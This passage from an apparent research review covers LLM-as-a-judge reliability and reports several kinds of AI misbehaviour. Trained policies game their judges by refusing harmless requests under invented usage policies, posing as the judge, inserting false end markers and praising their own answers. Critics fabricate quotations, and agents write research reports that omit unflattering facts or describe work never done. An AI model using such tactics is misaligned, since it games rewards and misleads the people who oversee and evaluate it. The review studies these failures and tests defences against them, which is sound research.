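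Judges with and without reasoning looked about equally good on ordinary test answers. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the strong judge, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 88 and an 8-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 89.

In training, judges without reasoning ended up giving most policies the highest possible score, while the strong judge's scores for those policies fell sharply. Larger judges only delayed this. A penalty for moving too far from the original model didn't prevent it, and neither did marking criteria that the strong judge wrote for each request. But when the judges reasoned, the strong judge's scores rose along with theirs.

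Liu and colleagues read the answers behind this apparent success and found that the Llama 3.1 8B policy had learned to refuse harmless requests, such as one for a short essay about good habits. It invented a usage policy that banned the request, marked its answer as finished, and then added what looked like an independent assessment praising the refusal. It did this consistently across the roughly 100 answers they inspected. In one case, the strong judge treated the invented rule as real in its reasoning and gave the refusal 9 out of 9.

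The praise is an embedded argument, and the invented rule is a false claim that would justify the refusal if it were true. The result fits the view that judges treat claims in a text as facts unless something looks wrong. But the false end marker is closer to prompt injection, and the study didn't measure how much each part contributed. The strong judge's prompt already included rules against such tricks, and adding rules against this one didn't stop it.

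The policy took a long time to find the strategy. Its scores rose slowly for 700–1,000 steps, then quickly. At 1,024 or more answers per step, the slow period covered more than 700,000 attempts. If learning depends on exposure, we would expect this kind of delay for a rare pattern that the judge usually accepts, but nobody measured how often the early policy wrote anything similar.

The same policy did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a popular benchmark in which a different judge, GPT-4.1, compares pairs of answers. It scored about 90% on creative writing, higher than Gemini 2.5, and 39% on the benchmark's harder prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs, scored 91% on creative writing and 86% on the harder prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. That policy invented extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's. The two Qwen policies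 in the first experiment didn't do as well.

The policies fooled the strong judge only when the small judges had learned from its reasoning; when Liu and colleagues trained small reasoning judges without it, the policies fooled only the small judges. They take this as a sign that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning is valuable. A less favourable interpretation is that the small judges had copied the strong judge's weaknesses, so a policy that learned to exploit them could also exploit the strong judge. Copied weaknesses can't fully explain the result, because the strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, although OpenAI made both that model and the strong judge.

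### Training a critic alongside the policy

Kenton and colleagues used larger models and harder problems, similar to those in a US mathematics competition. The policy was comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The policy started with slightly lower accuracy but soon overtook the judge. The judge voted eight times on each answer, and the reward was the share of votes in favour.

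When the policy trained alone, its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while its reward kept rising. The policy took mathematical shortcuts, used authoritative language and sometimes declared a problem flawed. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers also included comments in which it posed as the judge. This is again closer to prompt injection than to argument. The study doesn't show how much each habit raised the reward.

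The judge's evaluations also got worse, even though its weights never changed. They shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, because the policy had found answers that made the judge check less.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against each solution. If the policy earned a reward of r, the critic earned 1 − r. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, and the judge remained accurate for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the 2-point difference in peak accuracy, because a developer without true answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

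Part of this stability might come from the debate runs' training settings. They used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions, which alone could have slowed reward hacking. But preliminary runs with a critic that didn't train alongside the policy did no better than the policy alone, which counts against this explanation. The comparison also pools only four debate runs and three runs without a critic.

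Simpler changes made things worse. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, the policy learned to exploit it faster. Making the policy write short, numbered steps, which ought to be easier to check, lowered its peak accuracy and made it fall faster afterward.

Elasky and colleagues, who didn't train their debaters, found that a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at recognising right solutions. Training can make a critic better at this, but it rewards the critic for winning whether or not the criticism is true. In early runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post with the same title as the paper that the policy's accuracy then collapsed. If the judge rejects every solution, right and wrong ones earn the same reward, so the policy can't learn from it.

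Kenton and colleagues kept the contest balanced by penalising critiques longer than a limit of 50 to 150 words, but such a limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake properly. The researchers think that without a restriction of this kind, debate training will normally end with the critic exploiting the judge.

Even with the limit, the critics weren't very honest. Their usual prompt told them to confirm correct solutions, which they often did early in training but rarely did later. Some of their criticisms identified real gaps, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. In another test, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Critics then invented quotations and accused the policy of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed them.

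The policy still did better with a critic than without one in that test, and even better when it could reply. This can happen because training depends on the differences between scores. A critic that makes the judge harsher towards every solution does little harm as long as it lowers the scores of wrong solutions more than those of right ones. In signal-detection terms, a policy can learn from a judge with a very strict criterion if the judge keeps some discriminability.

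Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time. The policy's accuracy rose there too, but the critic misled the judge with spurious criticism, and this exploitation got worse. Kenton and colleagues point out that the problems in that experiment were easier, and that the policy and judge could already handle most of them before training. They think this led Wells and colleagues to restrict the policy's reasoning artificially. Despite these differences, critics rewarded for winning learned to mislead the judge in both experiments, and the policy's answers improved anyway.

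Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept dishonest critics because developers would discard the critic after training and use only the policy's first answer. This defence is weaker when the critic and the policy are the same model, as they were here, because the deployed model has also practised making up objections. None of these experiments tested whether the habit carries over to other tasks.

Telling a model to be honest is a weak safeguard when the reward favours something else. Critics prompted to be honest ended up behaving the same way as critics told only to attack. The reward can also override bad instructions. Policies told to give wrong answers learned to solve the problems correctly because that earned more reward. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found a similar limit in models trained to change another model's beliefs. Showing them examples of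 honest persuasion reduced their use of misaligned strategies by 16–45%, but the study concludes that such examples can't reliably prevent reward hacking while the reward stays the same. Training also made the persuading model worse at detecting fabricated claims, which is a particular concern in self-play, where the same model may also have to judge or criticise.

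## Tests of defences

The simplest defence against embedded arguments adds a sentence to the judge's prompt. The most drastic ones hide the argument from the judge or replace its opinion with a test that software can run. Any of these defences can lower the false-positive rate (FPR) just by making the judge reject more texts, good and bad alike. A lower FPR is therefore weak evidence that a defence works unless the true-positive rate (TPR) is also reported, and several studies report only the FPR.

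### Warnings and stricter instructions

Hwang and colleagues told Qwen 2.5 14B to ignore attempts at persuasion and grade only the quality of the solution. On faulty solutions to competition maths problems, the instruction reduced the effect of appeals to consistency and pity, but not of appeals to identity and reciprocity. The test included no correct solutions, so it can't show whether the instruction would lower their scores.

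Cai and colleagues did measure that cost. They tested five defences on 10 of their judges, each a single sentence added to the prompt. The last two columns are calculated from the average rates:

| Condition | FPR | TPR | c | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 59.8% | 77.5% | −0.50 | 0.51 |
| Persuasive explanation, no defence | 75.6% | 88.7% | −0.95 | 0.52 |
| "Be conservative" | 69.6% | 85.7% | −0.79 | 0.55 |
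| "Determine your own answer" first | 72.5% | 86.7% | −0.86 | 0.51 |
| Warning that the explanation may bias the judge | 74.7% | 88.3% | −0.93 | 0.53 |
| Warning that the explanation may be persuasive | 74.8% | 88.8% | −0.94 | 0.55 |
| Summarise the explanation first | 75.8% | 88.2% | −0.94 | 0.49 |

The warnings changed almost nothing. Asking for caution removed 6 of the 16 points that the explanations had added to the FPR, but about three quarters of that improvement came from two small Gemma models. For the other eight judges, the FPR fell by only 2 points on average. Gemma 3 12B's FPR fell from 74% to 52%, but its TPR also fell, from 90% to 75%. Its d′ stayed at 0.64, which means it became stricter but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

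The averages also obscure opposite effects on different models. Summarising the explanation first lowered the false positive rate of Qwen3-VL-8B by 15 points but raised Gemma 3 12B's by 10.

Zhou found an extreme case of strictness in code judging. With a strict prompt, Llama 3.1 8B accepted none of the wrong programs and only 10% of the right ones. With a more balanced prompt, it accepted 92% of the wrong ones and 97% of the right ones, so it was of little use as a judge with either prompt.

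Warnings worked better on judges of web agents, at least as measured by false positive rate (FPR). *Gaming the Judge* told judges not to trust the agent's reasoning and to rely on the user's goal, the actions and the screenshots. Invented progress raised GPT-4o's FPR by 27 points without the warning and by 18 with it. For o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, the rise shrank from 7.5 points to 3. For Pixtral 12B, a small open model, the rise shrank only from 36 points to 32.

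*Gaming the Judge* suggests that its defences may mostly change how strict the judge is, and the signal-detection formulas support this. If the warning only made GPT-4o stricter, and its FPR on the original records fell from 29% to about 10%, invented progress would add about 18 points to the FPR even if it were as persuasive as before. The same change in strictness would lower TPR by about 17 points. The paper reports that strong warnings, or removing the thoughts, lowered judges' TPR by 10–20 points.

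A warning can also strengthen the bias it is meant to prevent. In the experiment with a wrong label from an earlier judgment, a warning had fully protected GPT-4.1's accuracy at assigning categories. But when the judge gave numerical scores instead, *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* found that a warning increased the effect of the earlier evaluation by 6.7%, and step-by-step reasoning increased it by 47.7%. The scoring test used a single task, so the 6.7% increase could easily be noise.

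How much prompt-level defences help depends on the model, even for simpler biases. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik compared nine strategies for reducing biases such as style, length and position bias. The best combination raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini Pro were small enough to be due to chance.

### Rubrics and longer reasoning

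A rubric lists what an answer must contain, so that the judge can check each item instead of forming a general impression. *Gaming the Judge* had each judge write a list of key points for the task before assessing the run. This reduced the effect of invented progress for some judges, but less consistently than the warning did. This may be because a rubric doesn't define what counts as evidence. If one item is "selects 30 March" and the agent writes in its thoughts that it selected 30 March, a judge that accepts the claim can tick the item without checking the click.

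Longer reasoning reduced the effect of invented progress on Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge. When the agent invented progress, the judge's false-positive rate (FPR) rose by about 36% with 1,000 tokens of reasoning and by about 22% with 8,000. These must be relative increases, because GPT-4o's FPR rose by 93% from a starting value of 29%, and a rise of 93 percentage points would have taken it above 100%. If Claude's FPR on the original records stayed near 16%, the increase shrank from about 6 percentage points to about 3.5. Reasoning beyond 8,000 tokens brought less benefit when the agent merely wrote in a confident style.

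Sampling the same judge repeatedly and taking a majority vote helped less. Increasing the number of votes from 4 to 32 reduced GPT-4o's relative rise from 93% to 84%. Voting averages out a judge's random mistakes, but a false claim biases every sample in the same direction.

Reasoning sometimes makes a judge worse. Hwang and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning tended to amplify the persuasive appeals, because the judge worked them into its own justification. For six of the judges that Cai and colleagues tested, reasoning before the verdict slightly reduced the effect of a plain explanation, but it also raised their ratings of wrong answers that had no explanation. Wrong answers with the explanation received an average rating of 0.73 out of 1 when the judges reasoned first and 0.70 when they didn't.

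Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that having judges reason and taking the majority of five votes could either reduce or increase their errors. They gave judges the correct answer and tested them on responses that contained no answer, such as a punctuation mark or a stock phrase that introduces a solution. The defence lowered the average false positive rate of Qwen2.5 72B, the share of these responses it accepted as correct, from 67% to 51%, but raised that of Qwen2.5 7B from 13% to 40%. On grade-school maths, the smaller model's rate rose from 13% to 88%.

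Judges that reason have a clearer advantage in training, as the experiments with small Qwen3 judges showed. Liu and colleagues add that this advantage depended on sufficiently high reasoning effort.

### Panels of different judges

Theory predicts that a panel of judges will share its members' tendency to accept polished wrong answers. Zhou tested a panel of one Qwen, one Llama and one Gemma judge, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed. The panel accepted 44% of the policy's wrong answers before training. After training, it accepted 55% in one run and an average of 65% over three runs. In the run with 55%, the other two judges made almost no difference, since the strictest judge alone accepted 57% of the wrong answers and 65% of the right ones, and the whole panel accepted 64% of the right ones.

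On programs from an untrained policy, which had not learned to get past the judges, a unanimous panel of three was stricter than its best member, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, but no better at discriminating. The panel's FPR was 16%, compared with 26% for the Qwen model. Zhou doesn't give the panel's TPR, but the members' individual rates put it between 70% and 87%, below the Qwen model's 95%. Even at 87%, the panel's d′ would be 2.1, slightly below the Qwen model's 2.3.

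### Judges trained on deceptive examples

Zhao and colleagues became interested in empty answers when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only stock opening phrases, which its judge kept accepting. To train a more resistant judge, they took 20,000 solutions written by GPT-4o mini, cut each one after its first sentence, and labelled the fragments as wrong. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on these fragments and 160,000 ordinary examples.

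The new judge accepted 0.1% of the empty answers on average, compared with 12.6% for the original Qwen model. A judge trained on the ordinary examples alone accepted 1.1%, so most of the improvement came from ordinary training. Adding the truncated solutions lowered the worst-case false positive rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. They barely changed the judge's agreement with human graders, which was 0.90 with them and 0.91 without them, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

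This protection may not extend far. The researchers kept their ten test strings out of the training data, but the strings closely resemble the fragments the judge learned to reject. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) used an automated search to find other strings of this kind. These strings fooled six open judges more than 90% of the time in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set, compared with 54–72% for the list from Zhao and colleagues. A judge that resists a fixed list may therefore have weaknesses the list doesn't cover. A judge that learns to reject empty answers also hasn't learned to find the false step in a complete derivation of 205.

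Training on real mistakes comes closer to that. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a proof checker that pairs a "proposer" with a "validator" and breaks a proof into finer parts. The validator can also learn by reinforcement from labelled errors in solutions. The tests used deliberately weak models, to imitate problems beyond a model's reliable ability. The table shows the FPR with gpt-oss-120b when each method may reject at most 5% of valid proofs:

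| Method | Putnam problems | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge | 100% | 45.6% | 100% |
| Vote of 16 judgments | 61.6% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| OSVerify | 29.6% | 15.3% | 42.0% |
| OSVerify with trained validator | 10.4% | 16.8% | 37.7% |

An FPR of 100% means that the ordinary judge could stay within the limit only by accepting every proof. Because the limit is the same for every method, these differences can't come from strictness, so this is the most convincing improvement in discriminability among the prompt-free defences. However, each set contains only 35 to 50 valid proofs, so the 5% limit amounts to one or two proofs. Training the validator cut the FPR by 19 points on the Putnam problems but by only 4 on First Proof, which the training data excluded.

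### Making the judge commit first

In Zhou's remedy, *commit-first judging*, the judge can still see the candidate answer but must write its own before comparing the two.

Telling the judge to solve the problem independently worked much less well than requiring it to commit to its own answer in writing. Zhou's ordinary prompt already included that instruction, but after the policy had trained against it, the judge accepted 89% of the wrong answers in a sample of 128. A stronger instruction, to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain, left the false-positive rate at 71.9%. With a written commitment, the rate was 1.2%, or about one wrong answer in the sample. The judge's own answer was right 97% of the time.

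Llama 3.1 8B improved almost as much. Its true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by 8 percentage points when it was an ordinary judge and by 91 points when it committed first.

In a stricter version, called blind solving, the judge answers the question before seeing the candidate. On the full set of 1,319 questions, this gave a false positive rate of about 1% and a true positive rate of 97%, both before and after the policy's training.

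Zhou also used blind solving as the training reward. In three runs with the Qwen policy, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. In three runs with a Gemma policy, the judge's false positive rate stayed around 0.5%, and the pass rate almost exactly matched the policy's true accuracy. Two of the five Gemma runs with an ordinary judge also showed no exploitation, so the three Gemma runs alone are weak evidence. A direct comparison on the answers from two exploited runs is stronger evidence. Qwen3 4B accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers as an ordinary judge, but 0.5% and 1.0% of the same answers when it solved the problems blind. The blind-solving reward stopped the policies from learning to persuade the judge, but it didn't improve their accuracy in any run.

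Part of the effect may come from longer reasoning, since the blind solver in the Gemma runs could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge had 256. Zhou's code experiment is a fairer comparison because the judge had more than 12,000 tokens in both conditions, and the benefit there was smaller. When the 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge chose the best of 16 programs, the gap between its acceptance rate and the true pass rate fell from 38 points to 23. Programs can't be compared by exact match, however, so the judge still had to decide whether the candidate agreed with its own solution.

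Committing to its own solution first made the smallest judge, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, worse. Its gap rose from 59 points to 64 when it wrote a sketch, and to 66 when it had to write a complete program. Its solutions were mostly wrong, so it was usually comparing the candidates with a wrong answer. The 14-billion-parameter judge did no better than the 8-billion-parameter one.

### Why solving first helped so little with images

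Cai and colleagues also told judges to determine their own answer first, and the FPR fell by only 3 points. This is consistent with Zhou's result, because the closest equivalent in Zhou's experiment, the instruction to recompute, also left most of the problem in place. Only Zhou tested requiring the judge to write its answer down and stick to it.

The judges of image questions could output only a letter as their verdict, and their reasoning was at the lowest setting. They never wrote their own answer to compare with the candidate's, so they may not have worked one out. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) makes its judges reason before each verdict, citing an earlier finding that this is more stable than multiple-choice formats. But a lack of room to reason can't be the whole explanation, because the six judges that reasoned first still rated wrong answers higher when they came with explanations.

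The judges' own accuracy matters too. Zhou's judge could solve 93% of its problems, while the ten judges of image questions could answer only 51% of theirs on average. Among those ten, the instruction to solve first tended to increase the difference between TPR and FPR more for the more accurate judges. The correlation, calculated from the published rates, is 0.83 with persuasive explanations and 0.60 with chains of thought. With the instruction, Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate judge, rejected 7 percentage points more of the wrong answers and almost no more of the right ones. Gemma 3 4B, the least accurate, rejected about 10 points more of both.

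A forced commitment would probably have lowered the FPR on the image questions. With exact matching and evenly spread errors, the FPR could be at most 49%, compared with 72.5% under the instruction, but the judges would also have rejected about half of the right answers.

The difference between text and images seems to matter least. Zhou's instruction to recompute failed on plain text, and invented progress misled GPT-4o even when it read captions instead of screenshots. Images may still matter indirectly by making questions harder for the judge. They can also make exact matching impractical. Some of the medical questions have answers such as "cardiomegaly", which means "enlarged heart", so Cai and colleagues needed a language model to label such answers.

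The best reading of the two studies is therefore that enforcement explains most of the conflict, and that the judge's accuracy limits what enforcement can achieve. Nobody has yet tested this by making judges write down their own answers to the image questions before they see the candidate's.

### Withholding the reasoning

A developer can delete an argument that misleads the judge before the judge sees it. On the image questions, this would lower the average false positive rate from 70% to 58%, but also the true positive rate from 87% to 77%. It would not fix the judge's other faults.

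Removing web agents' thoughts lowered the true positive rate by up to 13 points. A developer could reasonably delete the comments from a program, because they don't affect what it does. In a proof, the reasoning is what's being judged, so deleting it would leave nothing to judge.

Zhao and colleagues had unexpected success when they withheld the question from their judges. The judges had the correct answer, so on maths problems they could compare it with the response without seeing the problem. This reduced Qwen2.5 72B's false positive rate on empty answers to grade-school problems from 88% to zero, but only from 62% to 50% on a set of general reasoning questions. The method limits the judge's task to a comparison, so it works only when a correct answer is available.

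### Checking by running code

An argument can't change what a program does when it runs. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), the judge of a contest program can write and run its own tests, but it can't see the official tests or a reference solution. If it finds a valid input on which the program fails, the program is wrong, whatever its author claims. If it finds none, the program may still be wrong, and the judge has to decide how strongly the lack of failures suggests that the program is correct. At this point, an embedded argument could still convince the judge to stop testing.

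Alternatively, a model can write the check from the task description alone. This resembles having the judge commit to an answer first, but here it commits to a test, so two different correct programs can both pass. Zhou suggests using this approach to extend the method to open-ended tasks.

However, checking programs often reject good work. *VerifierBench* (2026) compared 36 configurations of agents that write such programs, and in all of them the programs were less reliable at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. Most of the false rejections it analysed came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. Some of these programs imposed requirements that the task didn't justify, though the study didn't measure how common this cause was. Some agents had tested their program only on solutions that met these invented requirements. If developers use such programs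 to select training data, they may repeatedly exclude legitimate ways of solving a problem. They can catch programs that reject every solution by running them on one known to be valid.

The defences compare as follows. Arrows show the change from an ordinary judge unless the row names another comparison:

| Defence | Study | Effect on FPR | Cost in rejected correct answers | Where it can't be used |
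|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning not to trust the agent's reasoning | *Gaming the Judge* | Rise from invented progress: 27 → 18 points (GPT-4o), 36 → 32 (Pixtral) | TPR falls by 10–20 points with strong warnings | No clear limit |
| Instruction to be conservative | Cai and colleagues | 76% → 70% | TPR 89% → 86% | No clear limit |
| Rubric | *Gaming the Judge* | Smaller rise for some judges | TPR falls; no separate figure | Tasks without definite requirements |
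| Longer reasoning | *Gaming the Judge* | Relative rise: 36% with 1,000 tokens of reasoning, 22% with 8,000 (Claude Sonnet 4) | Not reported | Cases that need an instant verdict |
| Unanimous panel | Zhou | 57% → 55% against its strictest member, after training | TPR 65% → 64% | No clear limit |
| Training on truncated solutions | Zhao and colleagues | 1.1% → 0.1% on empty answers, against ordinary training | Almost none | Untested without a correct answer |
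| Step-by-step proof checking | *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* | 62% → 30% on Putnam problems, against 16 votes | At most 5% by design | Answers without checkable steps |
| Committing first | Zhou | 72% → 1%, against an instruction to recompute | About 3% with blind solving; far more on problems the judge can't solve | Answers that can't match exactly; tasks beyond the judge |
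| Withholding the explanation | Cai and colleagues | 70% → 58% | TPR 87% → 77% | Proofs and other tasks where the reasoning is the answer |
| Model-written checking programs | *VerifierBench* | No comparison with an ordinary judge | Often high; some programs reject everything | Tasks with nothing to run |

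## Judges in working systems and the consequences for automated oversight

Almost everything known about how arguments persuade judges comes from experiments. Companies rarely publish how often a judge in a working product accepts wrong answers. A successful argument is also hard to notice afterwards, because it leaves only an approved answer, which nobody has a reason to check.

DataRobot's *Judging judges*, a blog post by a software vendor, is one of the few accounts from a working system. The company had switched its question-answering system to self-hosted open models, and the results on difficult benchmarks looked like a breakthrough. After examining how the judge was grading, its staff now warn that confident but wrong answers can fool such judges. The post also promotes the company's own testing software, so this is an anecdote from an interested party. Zhao and colleagues began studying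 empty answers after another unplanned failure, a collapsed training run, but the stock phrases in that run didn't argue for anything.

### Model reviewers at scientific conferences

Peer review is the most visible place where model judges now read persuasive writing. The largest trial ran from August to November 2025 at AAAI, a major AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model wrote one clearly labelled review for each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. The reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. The model assessed each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages. It could run Python code to check the evaluations and mathematics, and it criticised and revised its own draft.

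The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace human reviewers, so an author who persuaded the model gained, at most, a favourable review for the humans to read. In a voluntary survey, 13.8% of the reviewers and chairs who responded agreed that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% disagreed. Respondents rated the AI reviews better than the human ones at finding technical errors but thought the AI reviews overemphasised minor issues.

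According to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), the organisers tested the system before the trial on papers with mathematical or logical errors and on adversarial inputs. Biswas and colleagues also inserted errors into published papers and found that the system caught more of them than a simple model reviewer did. Because these tests measure only whether a reviewer notices an error, the largest field trial provides very little evidence on whether a reviewer would treat the same paper more favourably if the authors argued their case better.

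Other conferences are still experimenting with AI feedback and reviews. In January 2026, ICML gave authors AI feedback on about 4,500 papers before its submission deadline and kept that feedback out of peer review. UT Austin's *Study Details* describes a study at EMNLP 2026 that compares the usefulness and factual accuracy of AI-written reviews.

### Papers written to impress a model reviewer

Experiments with whole papers fill some of the gap. In *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 wrote AI research papers using invented data, without running any experiments. Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed them. The researchers used 200 real submissions to the ICLR conference to set the pass mark, so that the panel would accept about the same share of papers as the conference did, 32%.

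The panel accepted 67% of the fabricated papers that claimed extraordinary improvements over earlier methods. Acceptance ranged from 32% to 54% for papers that instead used one other technique, such as selective comparisons or elaborate statistics. The study's headline figure of 82% comes from a lower pass mark.

These figures reflect both persuasion and fabrication. The reviewers saw only the text, and some of the papers might have deserved to pass if their numbers had been real. Cases in which a reviewer raised concerns about a paper but approved it anyway are more revealing. The o3 model raised concerns about the integrity of 38% of the papers with extraordinary improvements, and it still gave a third of those an accepting score.

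Jiang and colleagues recommend that a flagged paper not pass unless a senior reviewer overrules the flag. On the papers with extraordinary improvements, this rule would have changed about 13% of o3's verdicts from acceptance to rejection. It would also have harmed honest authors. In a test on 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, o3 flagged 82% of the fabricated papers and 45% of the real ones while reviewing them. When flagging was its only task, it flagged 98% of the fabricated papers and 84% of the real ones. The d′ for telling fabricated papers from real ones is about 1.0 in both cases, so removing the reviewing task made o3 flag more papers of both kinds without making it better at telling them apart.

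Jiang and colleagues exclude hidden instructions from their experiment, but they mention reports that authors have put them in real preprints to influence model reviewers. This is prompt injection, which a conference can ban and search for. Nobody seems to have documented a real author persuading a model reviewer by legitimate means, and it's hard to see how anyone would recognise a case, since a paper framed to score well with a model looks like any other well-written paper.

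Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, tested how much legitimate framing can raise a paper's scores from AI reviewers. Their system could rewrite a paper's abstract, introduction, related work and discussion, but not its data, figures, equations or proofs. It read the model's reviews, chose a strategy, revised the paper and kept the best version found in up to eight rounds. With Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini as reviewers, scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and 75% of the papers gained at least one point. Selecting the best version favors versions that received lucky reviews, so part of the gain could be chance unless the final scores come from fresh reviews.

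Changing the paper's story worked much better than polishing its sentences or tidying its tables. Emphasising strengths reliably helped, but trying to explain away weaknesses often backfired. The reviewers also sometimes treated discussing a limitation as fixing it. Similarly, judges of web agents accepted a claim that the agent had selected the right date.

A larger experiment found smaller and less regular effects. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two models rewrite 120 ICLR submissions in opposite directions on six dimensions. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then reviewed the rewritten papers. Averaged over all conditions, emphasising the reported evidence raised the overall score by 0.29 points, and playing it down lowered the score by 0.30. Making the vocabulary more sophisticated or simpler had almost no effect.

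The same kind of rewrite could raise one reviewer's scores and lower another's. A strict prompt lowered scores by an average of 1.36 points but didn't consistently reduce the effect of the rewriting, much as instructions to be conservative mostly shifted the criterion of other judges. Li and colleagues also found that rewriting with a reviewer's feedback wasn't reliably better than a second rewrite without it. This is in tension with the feedback loop that Yang and colleagues used, although their loop ran for more rounds and discarded the failures. Li and colleagues' rewriting models also had more freedom to change how results were presented, so some changes may have affected more than rhetoric.

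Like reward models, model reviewers seem to penalize caution more than they reward confidence. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, found that model reviewers systematically rewarded confident wording when the scientific content stayed the same. *When AI reviews science* (2026) found that bold and neutral versions scored about the same as the original, while cautious ones scored lower. The two results are compatible if confident wording helps mostly by avoiding signs of doubt. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, too, cautious claims of novelty lowered scores by 0.35 points, while assertive ones raised them by only 0.19. An author who carefully describes the limits of a result would therefore be at a disadvantage with such a reviewer.

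### Overstated results that nobody requested

Model-written research contains persuasive claims even when nobody has asked the model to persuade. The research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training method, then compared their results with a recent human method that the models hadn't seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for training speed, and that Fable's technique didn't improve performance.

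The models' write-ups made their work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol left them out. Both described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work those methods were based on.

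Owen and Bye say that the write-ups weren't directly untrue but omitted that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. A judge could check every sentence in such a report and still reach the wrong conclusion, a difficulty that most of the experiments with added arguments leave out. Epoch's researchers had to check each result themselves. No model judge took part, so the case doesn't show one being fooled.

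A benchmark of open research problems suggests that false claims are common too. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine AI agents each wrote 15 papers that followed up published work in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, could inspect the agents' code and logs as well as their papers. It failed 114 of the 135 papers on integrity, most often because they described work that the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted the records. The task descriptions had stated the rules in advance.

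The exact count depends on how strict the test was, because a paper failed if it failed any one item. GPT-6 Astra was also one of the nine agents, and it passed its own integrity review 11 times out of 15, while the next best agent passed 6 times. It may have been the most honest writer, but another judge needs to check a judge's result for its own model.

According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026), 58 of 64 self-assessments by the agents were too lenient. A judge that saw only the finished papers might have spotted some contradictions inside them, but it could not have checked their numbers against the logs.

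### What an acceptance is worth

How much harm a persuadable judge does depends on what people infer from its verdicts. If a judge accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right change by a simple rule:

odds after acceptance = odds before × TPR/FPR.

A judge with equal TPR and FPR has a ratio of 1, so its acceptance is no evidence that an answer is right. The first two columns below use the average rates from Cai and colleagues' image questions, with 30% of answers right. The last column uses Zhou's training judge, after a policy had been trained to produce answers it accepts.

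| | No explanations | Plain explanations | After training against the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| TPR | 76.7% | 87.4% | 96.5% |
| FPR | 57.6% | 70.3% | 90.6% |
| TPR/FPR | 1.33 | 1.24 | 1.07 |
| Answers accepted | 63% | 75% | 92% |
| Accepted answers that are right | 36% | 35% | 21% |
| Rejected answers that are right | 19% | 15% | 9% |

Out of 1,000 answers, explanations lead the judge to accept about 32 more right ones and 89 more wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right was already low, and it falls by little more than a percentage point. Someone who tracked only that share would miss most of the damage, because the number of accepted mistakes rises from 403 to 492.

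After training, 21% of the answers the judge accepts are right, compared with 20% of all answers. Its rejections are still informative, since only 9% of rejected answers are right, but it now rejects just 8% of all answers.

### Why scores, selection and training suffer differently

A benchmark reports the share of answers accepted, so the general rise in acceptance directly raises the score. The ranking of systems can stay the same if they all explain their answers equally well. If they don't, a judge this weak can badly distort the comparison. With the rates in the first column, the pass rate is 57.6% when every answer is wrong and 76.7% when every answer is right, so even the largest possible difference in accuracy changes the score by only 19 points. A system that gives bare answers would have to be right 93% of the time to match the 75% pass rate of a system that explains its answers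 and is right 30% of the time.

Even if every system adds explanations, a 10-point lead in accuracy shrinks to 1.7 points in pass rate. On 1,000 questions, a single system's pass rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so chance could easily hide or reverse that lead. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) warn that model-judged benchmarks can produce confident rankings that are largely noise.

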